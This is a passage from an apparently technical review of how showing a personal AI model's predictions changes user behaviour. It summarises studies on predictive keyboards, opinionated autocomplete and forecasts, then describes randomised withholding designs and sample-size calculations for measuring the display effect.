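Biased ratings also become training data, and Adomavicius and colleagues warn that they give the system an inaccurate view of what users like. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores an algorithm that adjusts the affected ratings afterwards. This adjustment needs a good estimate of how far the displayed prediction moved each rating, which is hard to get if everyone saw a prediction.

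### Captions that move toward the suggested words

Predictive keyboards are a clear case of predictions changing what people do, because the finished text records which words people chose. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption 12 photographs on a touchscreen. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the language model's confidence was high enough. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants, so each condition covered the same writers and a comparable mix of photographs.

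To compare the conditions, the researchers needed a measure that worked even when the keyboard had suggested nothing. For each word in a finished caption, they checked what the model would have suggested before the word's first letter, and counted the word as predictable if it was among the top three suggestions. They applied this rule to all 1,308 captions, including those written with the suggestions hidden, so the hidden condition works like a test of silent predictions, which a model makes but neither shows nor acts on. The researchers first corrected typos, without knowing which condition a caption came from, because misspelt words would have looked unpredictable and people left more of them in when they had no suggestions.

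| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visible | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |
| Visible when the model was confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Always visible | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |

The model's accuracy was 61% when people saw its predictions and 55% on comparable occasions when they didn't. This difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 8) is called a display effect. It can't come from the model learning, because the same model supplied the predictions throughout.

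Most of the effect came from people writing fewer unpredictable words. When suggestions were always visible, captions had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (interval 0.68 to 1.60) and 0.38 more predictable words, though the interval for the second difference just includes zero.

Arnold and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is substitution, as when a writer accepts "man" instead of typing "hitter". The other is skipping. Suppose someone means to end a caption with "on a green tennis court", but before they type "green", the keyboard offers "tennis". They tap it, and the caption leaves out the court's colour. If the model would not have suggested "green", skipping it also removes one of the model's errors. A caption with 8 predictable words out of 12 becomes one with 8 out of 11, and the model's accuracy on it rises from 67% to 73%.

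To see how often a suggestion could lead someone to skip a word, Arnold and colleagues searched the 436 captions written without suggestions for places where the model would have offered the word after next. They found at least one in 299 captions. This doesn't show that people skip words when given the chance. But captions were 0.76 words shorter when suggestions were always visible, and in an exploratory analysis they contained fewer adjectives, especially colours.

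Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. During practice, 48 people ignored the suggestions and the software encouraged them to try again. The keyboard also had no autocorrect, so typing a word by hand was riskier than usual. On the other hand, its model was trained on general image captions and had no information about the individual writer or the photograph, and Arnold and colleagues expect predictive text to have more influence as predictions improve. Participants also liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard was most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always showed suggestions and 20 to the one that never did.

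### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Modern autocomplete can suggest whole sentences, which may contain ideas as well as words. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. A language model, instructed to take one side, offered suggestions whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

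Writers often evaluated the model's suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, and then built on those suggestions. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

The interviews make this account plausible, but the association in the logs is weaker evidence of cause. The model based its suggestions on the text so far, so a writer who was already heading toward a topic may have prompted the suggestion about it. Earlier experiments that Bhat and colleagues cite give more direct evidence of a causal effect. In those experiments, biased writing assistants shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

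In an experiment on investment advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*) asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally defensible. They had the AI argue for one of the six possible rankings, assigned regardless of the participant's first ranking.

They then varied two kinds of personalisation independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality. Context-based personalisation framed the arguments around the participant's circumstances and values but kept the recommendation and evidence the same.

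Only context-based personalisation reliably changed decisions. With it, 59.2% of people revised their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). These people also felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, and they were no more willing to return to it. A sample of 240 could miss small differences in those ratings. Still, a developer can't rule out conformity by showing that satisfaction scores stayed the same.

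People who began further from the AI's ranking moved more toward it but judged its advice less correct. They probably moved more partly because they had more room to move. The experiment also had no group that ranked the stocks twice without talking to an AI, so it measures what personalisation added, not the full effect of the conversation.

In both studies, researchers chose the position that the AI promoted, and the AI did not forecast what the person would do. The studies are evidence of how people respond to suggestions, and people may respond differently to an explicit forecast of their own behaviour. In an assistant, forecasts and suggestions often overlap, because the assistant shows the person's predicted next sentence or action as a suggestion.

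### Predictions that people resist

An explicit forecast can provoke reactance and push a person away from what it predicts. Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, and their urge to restore that freedom by doing the opposite.

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes an early test by Hannah and colleagues (1975). Participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between pairs of card designs. Partway through, the experimenters told them that the test had predicted their upcoming choices and that its accuracy was low, medium or high. People who were told the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who were told it was low. The predictions were hypothetical, and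 participants were paid the same whatever they chose, so defying the predictions did not reduce their pay.

Gorny and colleagues recruited 754 people in the US and UK to play a dictator game for real money, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. Everyone chose how to divide 200 points, worth £2, and found out afterwards which role they had. Before they chose, a tool used their answers to demographic questions to predict whether they would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points.

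One group saw the tool's predictions about its members, and a control group didn't. In a third group, participants saw a prediction only if someone described as a human expert had approved the tool. All three groups read about the tool and its accuracy, so comparing the first two isolates the effect of seeing a prediction about oneself.

The tool was not very accurate. It was correct for 61.7% of past games, which participants learned was an 85.1% improvement on random guessing. But about 70% of the past decisions fell in the middle range, so predicting that range for everyone would have been more accurate.

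The researchers measured how far each gift fell outside the predicted range, counting gifts inside the range as zero and gifts below it as negative. The average was −2.9 percentage points in the control group and −4.3 in the group that saw its predictions, which is not a significant difference. But people who saw a prediction gave significantly less overall, averaging 31.5% of the money compared with 35.8% in the control group, a drop of about 12%.

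Both results can hold because the ranges are wide. If the tool predicts that someone will give 51–100 points, they can cut their gift from 100 to 60 and the prediction is still correct. A model's accuracy can therefore stay about the same even when people change what they do because they saw its predictions. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Gorny and colleagues checked for this and found that participants who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire gave about 3.8 percentage points less, relative to the predicted range, if they saw a prediction. They ran this analysis after the main tests, so it is suggestive at best.

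It isn't clear that reactance explains the fall in giving. People who saw no prediction because the human expert had rejected the tool gave the least. They gave a share of the money about 6.7 percentage points lower than the control group did, although they didn't differ significantly from people whose expert had approved the tool. They can't have been defying a prediction they never saw. Perhaps they disliked having somebody else decide what they could see. Whatever the reason, telling people that a prediction is being withheld may change their behaviour, which matters in any design that compares shown with hidden predictions.

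### Choices that change because an AI is predicting

Everyone in the dictator game knew about the prediction tool, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of knowing about it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this effect in four experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction, and the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

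In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the rates were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random device. Across both experiments, belief in an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). A chat with a language model, designed to make people feel understood and predicted, made no significant difference.

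None of the experiments used a predictive AI, so the effect came entirely from what people believed. Naito and Shirado attribute it to some participants treating their own choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted. These participants would take choosing only Box B as a sign that the AI had predicted that choice, and therefore that the box was full.

This explanation is incomplete. Participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. Someone with that belief who treats their choice as evidence should expect $1.86 from Box B alone (62% of $3) and $2.14 from both boxes ($1 plus 38% of $3). Box B alone would pay more on average only if they thought the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. People who took one box also had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy to those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in how closely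 they tie their action to the one they expect to take, but a simpler motive, such as a vague wish to avoid displeasing the predictor, could produce the same choices.

People also respond this way to predictions by a human expert. In a third experiment, 303 people read three stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases when nobody predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI did and 36.6% when a human expert did.

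The fourth experiment is the closest to an online evaluation. Each of the 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, though its predictions never changed. Among participants predicted to take both boxes, the share who took only one fell over the rounds to 30.6%, which raised the AI's accuracy to 69.4%. In the other group, accuracy was only about 50%, with no clear trend.

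Money may explain most of what Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, and anyone who chose only Box B earned nothing that round. People could learn from this to take both boxes without believing that the AI could foresee their choices. The prediction still caused the change, because the experimenters used it to decide how to fill the boxes. Similarly, if a personal assistant predicts that its owner will cook and so never offers to book a restaurant, eating out takes more effort and the owner may cook more.

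Even in the last round, 30.6% of participants took only one box, about twice the 15.3% who did so in the random condition of the second experiment. Naito and Shirado take this to mean that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. The result is reasonable evidence for that, but the comparison group belonged to a different study and made only one choice, so the comparison is weaker than one with a random device in the same experiment.

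These results complicate the use of silent predictions as a baseline. Someone who knows an assistant is predicting their behaviour may act differently even when it shows them nothing. Asking people for their own forecasts has a similar problem. Sherman (1980) found that people's forecasts of their behaviour changed what they then did. If researchers ask someone every morning what they plan to do, hoping to record their unassisted behaviour, the question may change what that person does that day.

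### When people conform, resist or carry on as before

None of these experiments varied all the plausible causes, and they used very different tasks, so any explanation of why a prediction produces conformity or reactance is tentative. Confidence in the predictor clearly had an effect, but in opposite directions. Television viewers followed predictions only when the system seemed reliable, while Hannah and colleagues' participants defied predictions more when the experimenters described the predictions as accurate.

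The purpose of the prediction may explain this. A viewer who isn't sure whether a programme deserves three stars or four can treat a good system's prediction as useful information. But a prediction that someone will pick the left-hand card gives them no information about which card is better. It only implies that their choice was never really open, and the implication is stronger when the predictor is more accurate. Gorny and colleagues build a simple model on this idea, in which people value believing they have free will and can support that belief by departing from a forecast. However, Naito and Shirado found no association between beliefs about free will and choices in their task, so the idea needs more testing.

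Wording probably matters for the same reason. Participants in the dictator game saw an explicit prediction of how much they would send, whereas keyboard users just see three words above the keys. People have less to defy when a prediction is offered as help. Suggestions also save work, but that can't fully explain the shorter captions. If people had only wanted to save taps, they would have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but those captions were the longest.

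People also seem easier to influence when they haven't yet made up their minds. The autocomplete users read suggestions while still forming their ideas, and the investors were choosing between stocks with no clear winner. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible to the AI's advice. A settled habit or strong preference would presumably make someone harder to influence, but none of these experiments randomly varied how settled people were.

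A study may find no effect for several reasons. People may distrust the system, as in the television study, and that could change as they come to rely on it. The prediction may be too coarse to capture the change, as in the dictator game. Or some people may conform while others resist, so that the two effects cancel out in the average. Because a personal model predicts one person's behavior, an average effect of zero across a population is little evidence of whether that person conforms.

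### From one session to months of daily use

These experiments were short. The dictator game took about ten minutes and involved a single choice. The caption writers used each keyboard for four captions and a practice sentence, and the repeated version of Newcomb's problem had only five rounds. An assistant on someone's computer, by contrast, may display thousands of predictions over several months.

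Some of the laboratory effects should be smaller in daily use. Researchers often chose tasks in which people had little at stake or no prior opinion, such as rating an unfamiliar programme or a photograph of strangers flying kites. Much of ordinary life consists of routines and obligations that seeing a prediction won't change. In the television experiments, researchers shifted predictions by as much as 1.5 points. A good personal model's predictions would usually be closer to what the person was going to do anyway, so if people move a fixed fraction of the way toward a prediction, they would move less. Users may also learn to ignore predictions that are often wrong.

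Other effects could grow over time. Arnold and colleagues expect that writers could come to trust a keyboard more, and follow its predictions more, as they gain experience with it. Repeated choices may become habits that persist when the predictions disappear, which a single session can't reveal. And if a system trains on behaviour it has already influenced, its next predictions may reinforce that behaviour.

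In the two experiments that scored unchanging predictions, accuracy was 6 points higher when the keyboard's suggestions were visible, and it rose by 8.5 points over five rounds of the box game. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect and don't carry over directly to a desktop assistant, but a developer whose online accuracy has risen by a similar amount can't assume that the model learned anything.

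Measurements during ordinary use would be better evidence. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, that tests whether recommendations change what people watch. For each user, the researchers randomised which films from a set the site recommended, so they could compare recommended and unrecommended films for the same person. They also asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. This lets the researchers separate the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention from the effect of changing how good that person expects it to be.

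## Withholding predictions at random

The keyboard experiment compared one model's accuracy when writers could see its predictions and when they couldn't. A developer can build this comparison into a working assistant by choosing at random whether to show the user each prediction. The developer can then use the hidden ones, called silent predictions, to measure the model's accuracy when the user has no prediction in view.

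### One coin toss per occasion

On every occasion when the assistant has a prediction to show, the design works as follows:

1. The model makes its prediction, and the assistant saves it before the person has acted.
2. A random number decides whether the prediction appears. The assistant saves the result and the probability it used.
3. The person acts, with or without the prediction in view.
4. A fixed rule scores the action against the saved prediction, in the same way whether or not the prediction appeared.

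The developer should have the model generate hidden predictions at the same point as displayed ones. If the model generated them later from the day's log, it might use information that it didn't have in time for the displayed ones. The assistant also mustn't use a hidden prediction for anything except measuring accuracy. For example, opening the predicted document in the background would make it quicker to reach, so the person would be more likely to open it next.

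Suppose that an assistant's predictions match a person's next action on 68% of occasions when it shows them and 56% when it withholds them. These invented figures are its accuracy when shown and its accuracy when withheld. The display effect is the difference:

$$\text{display effect} = \Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{shown}) - \Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{withheld}) = 0.68 - 0.56 = 0.12$$

Each occasion has two potential scores, $Y(1)$ if the prediction appears and $Y(0)$ if it doesn't, but we observe only one. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, show that the difference between the two observed averages equals the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ if two conditions hold. Predictions must be withheld at random, so that shown and withheld occasions are alike on average, and a person's score must not depend on what other people saw. The second condition could fail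 for two colleagues who share a document, because a sentence suggested to one changes what the other writes next.

Under these conditions, the 56% measures how well the model predicts what the person does when no prediction is shown. The 68% is close to what an ordinary online evaluation would report. Showing predictions raises agreement by 12 points on average, and this effect is conformity minus any reactance.

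The display effect is a net figure, so it doesn't show how often the display changed what the person did. If predictions match the person's actions 68% of the time when shown and 56% when withheld, the display turned a miss into a match on between 12% and 44% of occasions. If it did so on 44%, it also turned a match into a miss on 32%. Any change that an experiment detects is a lower bound on a firm's performative power, as Hardt and colleagues define it. Here, the firm can change at least 12% of this person's next actions by showing its predictions.

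Repeating the comparison over time helps explain a rising score. Suppose the assistant's predictions were 54% accurate when shown and 50% when withheld in March, and 68% and 56% in June. Accuracy rose by 14 points when predictions were shown, but by only 6 when they were withheld. Those 6 points could come from learning, drift or carry-over from earlier displays. The other 8 come from the display effect, which grew from 4 points to 12, so they are not evidence that the model got better at predicting unassisted behaviour.

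### Micro-randomised trials

Researchers who design health apps have worked out much of the method. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. Five times a day, at moments such as the morning commute and lunch, the app randomly sends or withholds a suggestion. Over 42 days this gives 210 randomisations per person. A wristband counts steps in both cases, so the researchers can compare how much the same person walks after a suggestion and after none.

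The statistics are the same in HeartSteps and in the evaluation of a personal model. The HeartSteps researchers want behaviour to change, but in the evaluation that change inflates the model's score and has to be measured separately.

These trials need few participants because they compare people with themselves. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if participants were available for a suggestion only half the time. At 70% availability, 33 would be enough. The first HeartSteps trial had 37 participants, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses its data.

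Users count as "available" only when HeartSteps could send them a suggestion. The app never sends one to someone who seems to be driving or is already walking, and users can switch suggestions off for a few hours. The researchers exclude those moments from the comparison. A personal assistant would have similar exclusions, such as when its user is sharing their screen in a meeting, and the estimate of the display effect wouldn't cover those moments.

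Availability can also change during the trial. Liao and colleagues point out that disengaged participants may repeatedly turn the suggestions off. If people who find an assistant annoying keep silencing it, its display effect may appear to grow because the remaining occasions come from people who like it.

The effect also depends on how often the app has shown things before. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, call it a causal excursion effect, because it compares two brief departures from the trial's usual schedule:

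$$\beta(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_t(\text{past tosses},\ \text{shown}) - Y_t(\text{past tosses},\ \text{withheld}) \;\big|\; \text{available at } t\,\big]$$

The average covers every history that the earlier coin tosses could have produced. People may read each message when they get one every other day but stop looking when they get four a day. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, note that the effect therefore does not compare always showing something with never showing it. An assistant's display effect may differ between a trial, when it hides half its predictions, and after launch, when it hides none.

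The probability of withholding can vary between occasions, but simple averages then mislead. Suppose half of the occasions are easy, with 90% accuracy whether or not the prediction appears, and half are hard, with 30%. To be cautious, the assistant withholds 10% of its easy predictions and 50% of its hard ones. Accuracy is then 69% when predictions are shown and 40% when they are withheld, which looks like a display effect of 29 points although the display has no effect. Weighting each occasion by one divided by the probability of what was done, whether showing or withholding, corrects this and brings both figures to 60%. The assistant therefore has to save that probability along with whether the prediction was shown, and every occasion in the comparison must have a nonzero chance of both showing and withholding.

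### Occasion, day or person

A developer can decide at random whether to withhold predictions for each occasion, each day or each person. This choice affects what question the developer can answer and how much data that takes.

| Unit | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | What does showing this prediction do now? | Earlier displays may affect hidden occasions |
| Day | How does a day with predictions differ from a day without? | Far fewer coin tosses, and habits last overnight |
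| Person | What does having the predictions for the whole trial do? | Needs many people and gives no estimate for any one of them |

HeartSteps used the first two. Its walking suggestions concern roughly the next hour, so the researchers randomised each one. A separate prompt asked people to plan the next day's activity, so they randomised it once every evening. This gave 42 randomisations per person for the planning prompt, compared with 210 for the walking suggestions.

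Qian and colleagues describe BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, which combined randomisation by occasion and by person. Throughout the 120 days, the app decided at random whether to send individual messages. The researchers also wanted to know whether people walk more if they get an occasional day off from their step goal. Because that question is about a whole strategy, they randomly assigned each person to one version at the start and kept them on it.

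For a personal model, randomising by occasion is usually the best way to measure the immediate effect of displaying a prediction, and it is the only one of the three methods that can quickly give an estimate for a single user. Randomising by person measures a broader effect that includes habits built up over weeks. This effect may be larger than the immediate one if conformity accumulates, or smaller if people learn to ignore the predictions.

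Both trials can be run in sequence. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* starts with a four-week trial in which each participant gets a chronic-pain app either with or without prompts that adapt to them. The researchers will then use the frequency of prompts in this trial to set the probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

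### How many occasions a trial needs

Let $p_1$ be accuracy when shown, $p_0$ accuracy when withheld, and $k$ the number of shown occasions for each withheld one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of withheld occasions required:

$$n_0 = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{k} + p_0(1-p_0)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With equal numbers in each condition, $k = 1$, and 68% against 56% gives

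$$n_0 = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2176 + 0.2464)}{0.0144} \approx 253$$

The trial therefore needs 253 occasions in each condition, or 506 in total. If the assistant withholds only a tenth of its predictions, $k = 9$, and the formula gives a total of 1,480 occasions, including 148 on which the prediction is withheld.

| Share withheld | Withheld occasions | Total occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 253 | 506 |
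| 25% | 174 | 696 |
| 10% | 148 | 1,480 |
| 5% | 141 | 2,820 |

Withholding a smaller share of predictions takes less help away from the user but makes the trial longer. At 20 predictions a day, the trial takes 25 days if the assistant withholds half of them and 74 days if it withholds a tenth. However long the trial runs, the assistant must withhold at least 135 predictions, because the accuracy measured on them has to be reasonably precise by itself.

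These sample sizes are large enough to detect an effect but not to measure it precisely. If a trial with 253 occasions in each condition finds a 12-point difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. Detecting a smaller difference, such as the keyboard's 6 points (61% against 55%), takes about 1,060 occasions in each condition, roughly four times as many.

The formula also treats occasions as independent, but a person's occasions come in runs. Someone who spends a morning on one spreadsheet may give the model 20 easy predictions in a row. If a single coin toss covers the whole day, all 20 fall into the same condition, and one unusual morning can shift the result. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

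$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of occasions that share a toss and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. With five occasions a day and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The 253 becomes 455 in each condition, and the 148 becomes 266 withheld among about 2,660. Randomising by person is more demanding still. With 200 occasions per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 20.9, and the trial needs about 26 people in each condition.

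Correlation between occasions matters much less when each occasion has its own toss, because the easy morning contributes to both conditions and roughly cancels out. Liao and colleagues simulated trials with step counts as the outcome and a separate toss for each occasion. Correlations of up to 0.6 between successive errors did not affect power. So correlated occasions raise the 253 and the 148 when they share a toss, but not generally when each has its own.

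Differences between people still matter if the developer wants to generalise to other users. Suppose that ten people take part and their individual display effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average effect then has a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many predictions each person sees. Detecting an effect of 12 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 4.3 points or less, so differences between people alone account for most of the error the study can tolerate. In the keyboard study, Arnold and colleagues accounted for these differences by resampling whole participants, not separate captions, when they calculated their confidence intervals.

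### Randomising what the prediction says

A display effect of 12 points could arise even if the content of the predictions didn't matter. Any pop-up might bring a distracted person back to their work, which is what the model usually predicts. To test this, a developer can add a second random draw whenever the first toss comes up "show", to decide whether the assistant displays the model's top prediction, its second-ranked prediction or a prediction made for somebody else. HeartSteps similarly randomized both whether to send a suggestion and whether to suggest taking a walk or just getting up from a chair.

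In this invented example, the assistant logs the model's first and second choices every time and compares the person's action with both.

| What the assistant displays | Person does first choice | Person does second choice | Person does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| First choice | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Second choice | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Another person's prediction | 55% | 14% | 31% |

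The content of a suggestion matters, because people seem to move toward whichever plausible option the assistant displays. Displaying the second choice makes people 10 points more likely to do it. When the assistant displays something other than the first choice, the share of people who do the first choice falls slightly, to 52% and 55%. That share would have risen if the appearance of a suggestion had caused the whole 12-point effect.

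If the first choice had also risen to 68% when the assistant showed another person's prediction, the specific prediction would have had no influence, and the developer should look for an effect of the interruption. But another person's prediction isn't a perfectly neutral comparison, because it may sometimes be the same as the user's own, or look so odd that the user starts to distrust the assistant.

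Sending a neutral message is a gentler alternative to withholding one. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a planned trial that will send one of three reminders at random at each mealtime. One emphasises what the person stands to lose, one refers to how consistently they have been logging meals, and one is a plain reminder. Since every mealtime has a reminder, any difference must come from the wording, but the trial can't measure the effect of sending a reminder compared with sending none.

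Lin and Qian analyse several options at once when the outcome is yes or no, using a ratio to compare each option with no treatment. In the table above, displaying the first choice makes people 68/56, or 1.21, times as likely to do it. Their method gives valid estimates even if the researcher's model of how people behave without treatment is wrong, as long as the randomisation probabilities are known. This is useful for personal assistants because a person's full history is very hard to model.

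If the prediction is a number, the developer can alter it slightly, as Adomavicius and colleagues did with predicted ratings. If the running app showed 60% on some dry mornings and 80% on others, chosen at random, the runner would run on 72.5% of the first group and 77.5% of the second. Her running rate would rise 5 points when the forecast rose 20, so the developer could calculate a response rate of 0.25, which wasn't possible from the log of a stable forecast. Mornings with no forecast would show her unassisted rate of 70%.

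Detecting a difference of 5 points here takes about 1,170 mornings at each forecast, which is more than six years for one runner even if it never rains. The app would have to combine results from many runners, which would give only their average response.

### Problems with hidden predictions, and some remedies

Someone used to seeing three suggested words above their keyboard will notice when they vanish, and may pause or type more carefully. The withheld score would then measure how people behave when a feature seems to have broken. Announcing each missing suggestion could also change behaviour, as it may have done in the dictator game. It is better to explain at sign-up that the assistant sometimes withholds suggestions for testing, without saying when. The problem is smaller for assistants such as Coco, whose suggestions appear only occasionally, because a missing pop-up leaves no visible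 gap.

Arnold and colleagues point out that new content captures attention, so a suggestion that appears suddenly may have more influence than one that is always visible. If a product normally shows predictions constantly, a trial that switches them on and off could therefore overstate the effect of displaying them. Hiding predictions for whole days would avoid the frequent switching but require a larger trial.

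Conversely, people may not see a prediction the assistant showed. While testing HeartSteps, the researchers found that participants missed about one suggestion a day because they had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket. The researchers raised the chance of sending a suggestion to 60%, according to Qian and colleagues, so that people would get three a day and see about two. If a third of displayed predictions go unseen and have no effect, a measured display effect of 12 points implies an effect of 18 points when people looked.

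When an assistant books a table because it predicts that its user will eat out, the booking shouldn't count as a correct prediction, because the user made no independent choice. The user can cancel, but not cancelling is weak evidence that they would have made the booking themselves. The assistant should hold back on a random share of occasions and let the user act, so that the developer can score those predictions against real choices. If a booking is urgent, the assistant could wait a few minutes before acting. How often users reverse the assistant's actions is also worth recording, but as a separate figure.

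Accepting a suggestion often takes less effort than deciding whether it is right. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, observed programmers accepting suggestions that looked similar to what they had meant to write but that they might not need. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes a tool that tests whether students check suggestions before accepting them. It deliberately inserts a few that conflict with what the student is trying to do, such as code that counts down when they need to count up, so a student who accepts one probably wasn't checking.

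A person also can't click on a withheld prediction, so the score can't be based on clicks. It should instead be based on what remains after the person has had time to make changes. Arnold and colleagues did this with finished captions. For code, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) describes in its acknowledgements how GitHub's telemetry tracked what became of suggestions, using edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) to find approximate matches. A developer could compare hidden suggestions with the final code in the same way. This would also pick up influence that clicks miss. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) notes that a rejected suggestion can still guide a programmer's thinking by reminding them of a function they had forgotten.

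How long to wait is a matter of judgement. The HeartSteps team counted steps for 30 minutes after each decision because they thought 15 minutes might not give people time to respond and an hour would include too much unrelated walking. If an assistant waits longer, other predictions may also appear before the score is final. To handle this, Lin and Qian's method uses only occasions that were not followed by another display within the window, and gives them extra weight. If the window contains two more occasions, a quarter of the data remain when half of predictions are withheld, but only 1% remain when a tenth are withheld.

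Every hidden prediction might have saved someone time, so it makes sense for a useful assistant to hide only a small share. Health trials usually have the opposite problem of burdening people with too many messages, which is why BariFit sent no activity suggestion on 70% of occasions. A developer should always show predictions that would be harmful to hide, such as a warning that someone is about to email the wrong person, although the trial then won't measure the effect of displaying them. For less urgent predictions, the assistant can wait until the person has committed to an action and then offer to help with the rest of the task.

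**Carry-over.** People may remember earlier predictions when today's is withheld. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of a HeartSteps user who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar for lunch, then remembers it and goes the next day, when the app has suggested nothing. In a personal model, the same delay would make a withheld prediction look accurate because of an earlier display. Accuracy on withheld predictions would then overstate how well the model predicts what the person would do if they had never used the assistant, and the display effect would understate the assistant's total influence.

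The bias can also go the other way. If a displayed prediction prompts someone to answer an email now instead of after lunch, the model scores a match now. After lunch, it may predict the email again, this time with the prediction withheld, and score a miss. The display changed only the order of the person's tasks, but it raised accuracy when predictions were shown and lowered it when they were withheld. Qian and colleagues describe a similar possibility in health apps, where someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later. Longer blocks, separated by unscored gaps, reduce both kinds of contamination. They don't remove lasting habits, which must be measured separately.

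### Hidden predictions in deployed products

Companies already run randomised experiments on how they display predictions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports several that randomly assigned some users of VS Code, a code editor, to different versions of Copilot. Turning off a feature that progressively reveals suggested code reduced the number of accepted suggestions by 10.2% and the number shown by 6.5%. The change to the display alone therefore reduced acceptances per shown suggestion by about 4%.

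Another of these experiments comes closer to random withholding. Both groups used the same trained model, but for one group Copilot suppressed suggestions that the user had already ignored in another mode. This reduced the number shown by 5.3%, just short of statistical significance. These experiments counted the suggestions that users saw, accepted or ignored. The counts help improve the product, but they don't measure how often programmers would have written the suggested code themselves.

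Coding tools also produce large numbers of predictions that nobody sees. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that JetBrains's code editors show only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Programmers accept about 30% of those shown. The unseen two thirds could serve as silent predictions, but if the tool hides the suggestions it rates as less useful, the two groups would differ in quality before anybody saw them, and comparing them would not measure the effect of showing a prediction.

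It is hard to find published measurements of how seeing a deployed personal model's predictions changes what people do, and the keyboard experiment remains one of the clearest. A company in JetBrains' position could measure this with little extra work by hiding a random tenth of the completions it would otherwise show and checking whether programmers write the same code anyway.

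## Separating a person's lasting adaptation from the model's learning

Randomly withholding predictions doesn't remove the effects of earlier ones. A programmer who has accepted thousands of completions may write differently even when the editor hides one. To measure such lasting changes, a developer has to compare long-term users with people who have used the assistant less or not at all.

An experiment at Google DeepMind found that people's response to an AI can change through use alone. In the experiment, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One version had a summary of the person's answers to an intake survey, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and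 the control version kept nothing from one day to the next.

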